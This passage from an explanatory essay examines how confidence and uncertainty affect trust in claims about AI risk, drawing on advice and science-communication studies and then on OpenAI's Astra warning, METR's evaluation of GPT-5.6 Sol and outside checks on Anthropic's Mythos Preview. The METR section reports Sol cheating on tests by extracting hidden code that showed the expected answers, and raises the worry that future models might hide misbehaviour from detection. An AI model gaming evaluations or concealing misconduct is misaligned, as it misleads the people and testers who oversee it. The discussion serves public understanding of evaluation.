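It was reasonable for participants who knew nothing else about an adviser to rely more on one who was 95% sure than on one who was 30% sure. Many of those who didn't buy feedback may have found it too expensive. But participants checked least when they were about to rely on the advice most, which is when an error would do the most damage.

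Even with plenty of feedback, people aren't good at correcting for a speaker's overconfidence. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) illustrates the correction with two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on their last maths test. Anna had been sure she got everything right, while Emma had guessed 60%. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. Anna was 30 points too confident last time and Emma 10 points too modest, so Anna's real chance is nearer 60% and Emma's nearer 80%, which makes Emma the better person to ask.

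Stanciu and Fiser tested whether 60 people would correct a player's stated confidence for calibration, meaning how well that confidence matched the player's accuracy. Participants watched two fictional players search for an alien 120 times, and saw how confident each player was and whether each was right. They then had to bet on one of the players whenever the two disagreed. Their bets didn't follow the corrected confidence as predicted, although calibration had some influence.

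### Do careful thinkers fall for confidence?

Some listeners distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Low scorers took high confidence in forecasts about investments, products and sport as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert, unless certainty seemed possible.

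A listener would be wrong to trust an engineer less for sounding sure about what OpenAI's logs show, but certainty that AI will or won't destroy humanity is a reason for doubt.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. This is a sensible cue, because a person who is 90% sure of everything isn't distinguishing what she knows from what she is guessing. A speaker could fake the variation, but that would be harder than faking a firm voice, because she would have to choose what to sound unsure about.

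### Why catastrophic forecasts give so little feedback

Suppose one speaker says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another says 1%. A year passes without one. The first speaker had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second had given it 99%, so the quiet year favours the second by a likelihood ratio of

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

A listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be about 52% confident in the second speaker.

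The ten ordinary forecasts discussed earlier are much more informative. Each of the seven that came true favours the 95% speaker over the 70% speaker by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Each of the three that failed favours the 70% speaker by a factor of 0.30/0.05, or 6. If the forecasts are independent, together they favour the 70% speaker by about 25 to 1. A listener would need about 34 years without a catastrophe to get equally strong evidence about the two catastrophe forecasters. Both would probably have changed their estimates by then.

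A catastrophe would be evidence favouring the first speaker by 10 to 1, but it would help people judge the two speakers only if it left survivors. So in practice listeners get almost no feedback, much like the participants in the no-feedback condition of Sah and colleagues' study, who followed the confident adviser almost completely.

The less alarmed adviser can be the more confident one. A speaker who puts this year's risk at 1% is 99% sure that nothing will happen, while one who puts it at 10% is only 90% sure. The 1% estimate is therefore the stronger claim, though it may sound cautious because the number is small.

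People on both sides of the debate have made very confident claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while Marc Andreessen called his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. These titles are what most people see, and neither expresses any doubt. But titles have to be short, so it would be unfair to treat these as their authors' exact estimates.

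It is hard to imagine a year whose events would disprove the title of either *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World." The book's title predicts what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so a peaceful year without superintelligence doesn't count against it. The essay's title has no deadline, so the world could remain unsaved for decades without proving Andreessen wrong. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Yann LeCun's about language models were specific enough for the public to see them fail.

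### From the laboratory to the debate about AI

The experiments show that people tend to follow the more confident speaker when they can't check who is accurate, but that clear evidence that the confident speaker was wrong often reverses this preference. The experiments concerned photographs, stocks and witnesses, among other things, so we can only infer that confidence has the same effect when people hear about AI risk.

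The effect may be weaker in the debate about AI. Sah and colleagues' participants saw a single adviser, had no loyalty to anyone and had no other useful information. People who follow the AI debate hear from many speakers, and most already like or dislike some of them. Rivals also publicise each other's failed predictions, so the public gets some feedback on short-range claims without having to look for it. Other differences could make the effect stronger. Looking up a speaker's record takes more effort than giving up a lottery ticket, and real speakers have voices and faces, whereas the participants only read a sentence on a screen.

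A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give people the same estimate of extinction risk from two speakers, one sure and one hesitant, and ask whom they believe. They could then reveal how both speakers had done on a dozen AI forecasts whose outcomes were already known. If the laboratory results apply here, people should favor the sure speaker at first and stop doing so if the record shows overconfidence. The test should include both warnings and assurances, because listeners may forgive overconfidence more readily in one than in the other.

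### What a listener can ask

A listener can test a speaker's confidence by asking for a claim that could turn out false. When an executive says on stage that his company has safety "completely under control", she can ask what he expects not to happen, by when, and how sure he is. If he answers, he has something to lose by being wrong. If he only repeats the phrase, she should give his tone no weight. She can also remove much of the tone by reading a transcript instead of watching the video.

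A listener can ask what would change the speaker's mind. A physicist who is certain that perpetual motion is impossible can readily answer that a working machine would. Someone certain that AI poses no danger might say he would reconsider if AI agents repeatedly resisted being shut down, and someone certain of disaster might name a method of control that kept working as models grew more capable. If a speaker can't think of anything, his certainty should count for very little.

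The speaker's forecasts on nearer questions are the best substitute for the missing feedback, especially forecasts about how AI systems will misbehave. If the things he calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time, the listener can treat his next "95%" on a similar question as roughly 70%. She can't correct his estimate of extinction the same way, because his record doesn't show whether that estimate is too high or too low. But it does show that he may well be mistaken when he says he is certain.

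Finally, the listener can choose which expert to check based on how much she is about to rely on each one. If she has ten minutes to check one of two experts, and one left her unsure while the other just convinced her, she should look up the one who convinced her.

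## Does admitting uncertainty about a risk cost a speaker credibility?

Speakers who hide their doubts often assume that listeners would think less of them for admitting any. Experiments on confident advisers seem to support this, but some compared a speaker who was nearly certain with one who was mostly guessing. An expert who describes a risk honestly usually expresses milder doubt, by giving a best estimate and saying how far off it could be.

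### Adding a range to an estimate

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned more for accurate predictions. In several of the studies, American football fans predicted the total points in upcoming games and then saw a statistical model's forecasts. Some saw only the model's best prediction for each game, such as 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

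In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, but the effect was small. In the ten studies about sport, it averaged around three percentage points and was statistically significant in only five. The effect appeared whether the advice was good or random, so adding a range apparently made bad advice slightly more persuasive too.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use the range to check their own guesses. A fan who predicted 70 points would learn that her guess was well outside the range, and might then prefer the model's. Most people have no estimate of their own for the risks of AI, so a range may be less useful to them.

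*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) compared numerical ranges with vague wording as ways of expressing uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom at 1,484,000. Some participants also read that it could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, while others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The vague wording lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers of the report by 0.28. The range had no significant effect on either.

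Readers of the vague sentence may have imagined a much wider range than the real one, which was only about 5% either way. But a second experiment casts some doubt on this explanation, because doubling the width of the range made little difference. In that experiment, the vague wording again lowered trust in the number, but not in its source.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in the people who had produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain lowered trust in both. In a British follow-up, ranges did similarly little harm to trust in projections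 of future deaths. This matters here because many warnings about AI are forecasts.

Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less. Such results seem uncommon. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect.

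Someone who learns that the hospital figure could be 10% or 34% is right to rely less on the 17%. But she has no reason to think worse of the scientist who told her, and people generally don't.

### Disagreement and open-ended risks

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments by whether the message expressed technical uncertainty (ranges, margins of error and probabilities), deficient uncertainty (a known gap in knowledge), scientific uncertainty (the general possibility that later research will change current conclusions) or consensus uncertainty (disagreement among experts or findings). They counted no harmful effects from technical uncertainty. Most of the harmful effects they found came from consensus uncertainty, which never helped a message. Deficient uncertainty had mixed effects, and few researchers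 had studied scientific uncertainty.

"Never hurt" is a little too strong. Their own table includes a 1995 paper by Johnson and Slovic in which giving ranges for chemical risks raised trust in the source but lowered people's opinion of its expertise. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information and Subsequent Treatment Decision Making?* draws on the same research to argue that admitting uncertainty can make a speaker seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. Listeners want both qualities, so an average effect of zero may come from a gain in one and a loss in the other.

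*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) also found a small negative effect. Across 43 articles, technical uncertainty made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (by 0.15 standard deviations), about as much as disagreement did (0.12). Neither affected how credible people found the message or its source.

Experts seem to lose more credibility by contradicting each other than by agreeing that they don't know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which half of the experts said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. People trusted these experts less than experts who all agreed that the matter was uncertain. If this holds for AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would lose less credibility by both saying that nobody knows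 how likely AI is to wipe out humanity than they do by contradicting each other.

*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (Stanford University, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Lauren Howe and her colleagues with 1,174 American adults. All read that global warming would raise the sea by about 4 feet over the next century. When the text added that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher. Howe's paper, *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), reports that giving a worst case without a best case did not raise trust. A range can also lose its benefit if the speaker adds that the full danger can't be measured.

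Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". According to Stanford University, this lowered the share with high trust to 4.9 points below that of people who had read only the 4-foot estimate. Gustafson and Rice record the combined message as having no significant effect, so the safest conclusion is that the sentence about storms cancelled the gain from the range. This reaction is odd, because the sentence gave readers a reason to expect more damage.

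### What kind of uncertainty do AI warnings express?

Few warnings about AI give a range as clear as "1 to 7 feet". Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no upper limit. Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The forum post that divided the danger into two parts put the chance of catastrophe between 0.005% and about 90%. People also hear these estimates alongside LeCun's view that the whole idea is silly, so they hear even a careful warning as one side of a dispute. In Gustafson and Rice's terms, warnings about AI catastrophe mostly involve gaps in knowledge and disagreement, which are riskier for a speaker than a margin of error.

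These experiments covered topics such as sport, unemployment, sea levels and disease, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. If they do apply, a researcher who says "between 2% and 15%, for these reasons" should lose little credibility, while one who says the risk is real but unknowable may lose some. But a researcher with no basis for a range shouldn't make one up to sound credible. Listeners should also remember that a range made even random advice more persuasive.

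### Treating "we don't know" as "it's safe"

Suppose a researcher says she doesn't know how likely it is that criminals could use a new AI model to shut down a power grid. A listener might doubt her expertise. Or he might trust it and conclude that if even she can't show there is a danger, nobody needs to take precautions. This conclusion can do more harm than distrust, because even listeners who trust her completely can reach it.

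He can avoid it by asking what he would do at each end of the range of plausible probabilities. By the rule given earlier, a precaution that costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above

5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

If the researcher puts the probability somewhere between 1% and 20%, the expected loss is between 10 and 200. Both are more than 5, so he should take the precaution. Her estimate is vague by a factor of 20, but that doesn't affect the decision, so he doesn't need to wait for a better one.

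If she says 0.1% to 20% instead, the expected loss is between 1 and 200, so he can't decide from the range alone and has to consider how plausible the high end is. If only 0.1% and 20% were possible, the precaution would be worthwhile as long as he gave the 20% more than about a 2% chance of being right. He might also pay for research that could raise the lower figure above 0.5% or bring the upper figure below it.

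The same rule can also weigh against a precaution. One that cost 300 would be worth taking only if the probability exceeded 30%, so an estimate of 1% to 20% would rule it out. If the cheap precaution worked only half the time, its threshold would double to 1%. A person can therefore use the same uncertain estimate to support testing AI models before release and to oppose a ban on developing them, without contradiction.

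### Separating ignorance from evidence of safety

Lohn (2026), of the Georgetown research centre CSET, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability of catastrophe hides how much the speaker doesn't know. He asks readers to imagine rolling a die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

Someone who had to give the probability of a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have a star, and he calls this 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from not knowing what is on the three hidden sides.

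For AI, he proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to 1, which he calls a confidence triplet:

[*C*, *N*, *I*]

*C* is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, *N* is her certainty that there won't be one, and *I* is her ignorance. The belief in catastrophe is *C*, its plausibility is 1 − *N*, and its probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6, and *I* is 3/6.

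In one study Lohn cites, a group of worried forecasters put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25%. This could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], from people who think they know everything relevant and consider a catastrophe fairly unlikely. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from people who know almost nothing and think the little evidence they have points three to one against a catastrophe. The next piece of evidence should barely change the first group's estimate. But if the second group's *N*, the weight they put against a catastrophe, rose by 0.003, their probability would fall from 25% to about 14%.

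A listener who treats "we don't know" as "it's safe" in effect counts the speaker's ignorance as part of *N*. Lohn shows how much this can matter, using two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they are certainty that nothing will happen, one standard method of combining the estimates gives about 4%.

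Lohn concedes that experts using triplets would still be putting numbers on the unknowable, and that different ways of combining triplets can give strange and conflicting results. Plausibility is also close to 1 for any claim that nobody has studied, however silly, so a high Plausibility can't justify much by itself. If an expert gave [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], her Belief would be below the 0.5% threshold for the cheap precaution and her Plausibility far above it, so the listener would still have to choose which one to act on.

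Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. An expert who says "there's no evidence that this is dangerous" would then also have to say whether there is any evidence that it's safe.

### Could tiny probabilities justify anything?

A speaker can exploit the precaution rule by claiming that the loss would be enormous. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. In the example above, raising the claimed loss from 1,000 to 10 million would lower the threshold from 0.5% to one in two million.

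But claiming a bigger loss doesn't add evidence for it. If the listener thought a loss of 1,000 had a probability of 1% and a loss of 10 million had a probability of one in ten million, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 1, and the precaution would no longer be worth 5. Speakers can also invent dangers to support opposite policies. One can say that AI might kill everyone, and another that slowing AI down might delay the cure for a plague that kills everyone. If neither has any evidence, the listener has no reason to favour either policy.

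He can still reasonably act on some small probabilities. People sensibly insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen, because they know roughly how often houses burn down.

Most estimates in the AI debate are not tiny. In each of the last two AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Critics have a stronger case when they say that such figures are invented, and the listener should ask how the speaker arrived at the low end of her range. In the example with a threshold of 0.5%, he would act on any risk from 1% to 20%. Raising the top of that range to 50% would hardly matter, but lowering the bottom to 0.1% would matter a great deal, because part of the range would then fall below his threshold.

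### What "cannot rule out" meant in August

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale for dangerous capabilities. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had treated the company's newest models as High in cybersecurity, one level lower.

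"Cannot rule out" is a claim about Plausibility. It means only that *N* is below 1, which is true of both [0.001, 0.998, 0.001] and [0.9, 0.05, 0.05]. A reader could easily have taken it for a legal hedge and assumed that the model was probably fine, or for a confession that the model was Critical, but the phrase supports neither conclusion.

How much weight the statement deserved depends on how readily OpenAI makes such statements. Suppose there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would say this if Astra were Critical, and a 20% chance if it were not. A listener who had put the chance that Astra was Critical at 10% should then have raised it to 33%. If OpenAI said the same about every new model, the listener should have stayed at 10%.

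OpenAI's actions were more informative than the phrase "cannot rule out." It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so it evidently thought the possibility was serious enough to justify a delay. On September 1, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. The pause would have been sensible even if Astra had tested below that level, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew the result. One confirmed case also doesn't show that the next risk a company "cannot rule out" will turn out to be real.

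### Three answers from one test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is about five and a half years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours.

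Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and more than 3,000 in boots. METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

Averaging the figures would give a meaningless number, because they differ mainly in what METR counted as success. The 11.3 hours may be too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. The 270 hours is probably too high, because finding the answer key doesn't show that Sol could do the work. A journalist could have used either figure from the same test for a dramatic headline.

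Although one measurement had failed, METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, which the failure did not affect.

The episode is also a reason to trust METR somewhat more. It reported that its best-known test had not worked on a leading model. It could instead have published the 11.3-hour figure from its standard method, and few outsiders would have known that the figure was fragile.

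### How industries have used doubt

Companies have sometimes encouraged the public to treat uncertainty about a risk as a sign of safety. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It said that the authorities did not agree on what caused lung cancer and that there was "no proof" that smoking was one of the causes. It also said, without offering proof, that the companies believed their products were not injurious to health. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 internal memo.

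The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell this story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) and show that a few of the scientists who defended tobacco later cast doubt on global warming. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* cites this history as one reason to fear that people would dismiss climate science at any sign of uncertainty. Her experiment suggests that stating uncertainty as a range doesn't have this effect. The tobacco companies relied instead on disagreement among experts, the most damaging kind of uncertainty in Gustafson and Rice's review.

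An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could copy the tobacco companies by pointing out, correctly, that experts disagree about the dangers. But it would be unfair to assume that everyone who says so is trying to manufacture doubt. The tobacco companies were disputing a large and growing body of evidence, while the evidence about AI catastrophe is thin. AI companies also issue many of the warnings themselves.

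To judge whether doubt is honest, a listener can look at what evidence the doubter asks for. An honest sceptic can usually name evidence that would change her mind, and wants someone to collect it. Unlike the tobacco companies, she also demands as much evidence for safety as for danger.

### Holding assurances to the same standard

"We found no sign of danger" is as uncertain as "we cannot rule out danger", although it sounds better. Suppose a company tests a model 100 times for a dangerous behaviour and never sees it. A model that showed the behaviour 10% of the time would almost certainly have done so at least once, so the result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a 1% rate would pass all 100 tests about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million conversations. The result is even weaker evidence if the tests don't resemble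 real use.

The decision rule applies here too. If a precaution is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.5%, an assurance that the risk is "probably under 1%" is no reason to skip it. To justify skipping it, the speaker would need evidence that the risk is under 0.5%.

METR's conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research is an uncertain assurance, and it deserves the same questions. The conclusion relied partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, though METR says they were checking for confidential information and that it did not change any conclusions as a result. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. These admissions make METR more believable without strengthening its evidence. A reader could reasonably accept the conclusion and still want safeguards in case it is wrong.

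METR also took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved and from OpenAI noticing and reporting it, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR can reasonably worry in both cases, because a fall in reported incidents could mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers normally don't get. So if a developer announces next year that its new model has caused far fewer incidents, people outside the company should find this less reassuring than it sounds.

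## How did the checks fare on the claims about Claude Mythos Preview?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the general public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Hardly anyone outside the company and its partners could test this claim at the time. Enough evidence has since come out to compare what a careful non-expert could have concluded in April with what people learned later.

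### What Anthropic claimed and published

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and exploiting it means building a working attack. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about. It described three examples, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers had already fixed the flaws in all three examples.

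Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model this capable. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the text has changed. A match would show that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash. It would not show that the flaw is real, because a hash can be computed from any text.

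The main published support for the word "thousands" was a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Anthropic's contractors reviewed them manually and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that the claim relies on "just 198 manual reviews". But 198 reports are enough for a decent estimate if they were chosen at random. The true rate of agreement would then probably be between 85% and 93%, whether the model had written 2,000 reports or 20,000. If the contractors had started with the most promising reports, the 89% would be too high. It also measures only agreement about severity, so it doesn't show how often the model flagged code that had nothing wrong with it.

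### Critics and defenders

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made that last point in April. In remarks quoted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that Anthropic could present its refusal to release the model as a public service, even though the refusal also kept experts from checking its claims.

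In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie said that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They noted that researchers had found similar models that caught nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible flaws in correct code. They didn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and they took its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness. But they objected that a private company had decided by itself which critical systems would get protection first.

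OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was harsher. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who announces he has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million.

Defenders thought the claims looked substantial and the restriction public-spirited. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said we were lucky that a company like Anthropic had such a model. Others took a middle position. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, for *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, that Mythos was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

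These people were arguing about at least four claims: that the model's ability was real, that the count of flaws was right, that no other model could do the same, and that Anthropic was right to restrict access. Someone could reasonably accept the first and doubt the other three.

### What each check supported in April

Comparing the headlines with their source was quick and useful. The opening paragraphs of Anthropic's announcement say that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Further down, the announcement describes thousands of vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser", along with other software. Many readers would take the second version to mean thousands of flaws in Windows or Chrome, which the first doesn't imply, so a careful reader would have believed only the first.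 A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, found no count of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's 244-page technical report on the model. The figure of thousands came from the announcement and an accompanying blog post, so anyone who assumed that the report backed it up was mistaken.

Different people were competent to judge each claim. Software maintainers are best placed to say whether a flaw is real, and they had confirmed the published examples by fixing them. Khlaaf and Schneier know what a proper evaluation should report, and they said that information was missing. But they hadn't tested the model, so their criticism was evidence that Anthropic hadn't proved its case, not that the model was weak.

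There was less independent agreement than there seemed to be. Eleven partners had publicly joined the project, but they also got early access and free usage. Google's participation was slightly stronger evidence, because Google competes with Anthropic. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He said he hadn't used the model, and he cited Khlaaf's explanation, so his opinion added very little evidence beyond Khlaaf's. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that "a large fraction" of his colleagues considered the announcement more of the same. That suggests real disagreement among experts, though it was his impression, not a survey result.

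Anthropic had commercial motives. The announcement brought it a lot of publicity, and it planned to charge partners once the free usage ran out. Altman's joke is wrong about who was paying, since Anthropic was giving away the $100 million, but companies often use free samples to win customers. Altman also had a motive, as the head of Anthropic's main competitor. According to Schneier, OpenAI announced that same month that it would keep a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public for the same reason, so any charge that restricting a model is fear-based marketing would apply to OpenAI too.

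The marketing charge weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a listener thought Anthropic would restrict a dangerous model 90% of the time and, for the publicity, a good but not dangerous one 45% of the time. The restriction would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which should have raised a listener's belief that the model was dangerous from 50% to 67%. There was some reason to think that 45% was too high. In February, SC World reported Anthropic's claim that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws, all of which human researchers had validated. Anthropic could have advertised that model as too dangerous to release, but it released it to everyone.

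Confidence was a poor guide because both sides were confident. Anthropic wrote that the model "reveals a stark fact". Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes a column in which Thomas Friedman took the news as a sign that superintelligent AI was arriving early. The Tom's Hardware headline calls Mythos a sales pitch, although the article ends by calling it "part-marketing, part-truth". Looking for statements that could turn out false was more informative. Anthropic had promised to report within 90 days and had published codes that would expose later changes to its descriptions, which at least gave people ways to check on it.

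Finally, the false-positive rate was unknown. Some people took the omission as a sign that the rate was embarrassing, and others ignored it. A hospital or a small business could still decide what to do, because the obvious precaution was to install security updates faster, which is inexpensive and worthwhile even if the model is overrated.

In April, the checks together supported a fairly modest conclusion. The ability was probably real, because outsiders had confirmed the examples, but the count was unproven and the public had little reason to think the model unique. The restriction was a defensible precaution that also benefited the company.

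### What the first outside test added

By mid-April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had run its own tests of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

AISI also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

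AISI acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Martin compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected systems once someone had given it access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10.

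These three numbers alone are weak evidence because there were so few attempts. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 could plausibly have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished 9 of 20 attempts between them, one would still finish at least three more than the other by chance about 37% of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

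The two versions caused much confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation, explains that some early test scores came from a weaker internal version and that Anthropic's partners received a stronger one on April 7. People who said that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview were often right about the weaker version. Epoch AI attributes the successes in the industrial simulation to the stronger version. If so, AISI's first report, though careful, underestimated the model that was already in use.

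### The ability was real, at least for exploiting flaws

Epoch AI separated finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that most of the April debate had lumped together. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

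This part of the claim mattered most for the restriction. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say they were most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic's main stated concern therefore has the best outside support.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws, partly thanks to Anthropic's free credits. More searching could explain the increase, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

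Reports from partners have the same problem. According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison measures the model's advantage only if Mozilla searched equally hard both times. The partners also depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic chose the examples in its update.

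The least favorable report comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in its code, but only one was real, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools had. Curl was an unusually hard test, because many other people and tools had already searched its code and had presumably found most of the flaws. The result still shows that the earlier tools were good and that Khlaaf was right to ask for a comparison with them.

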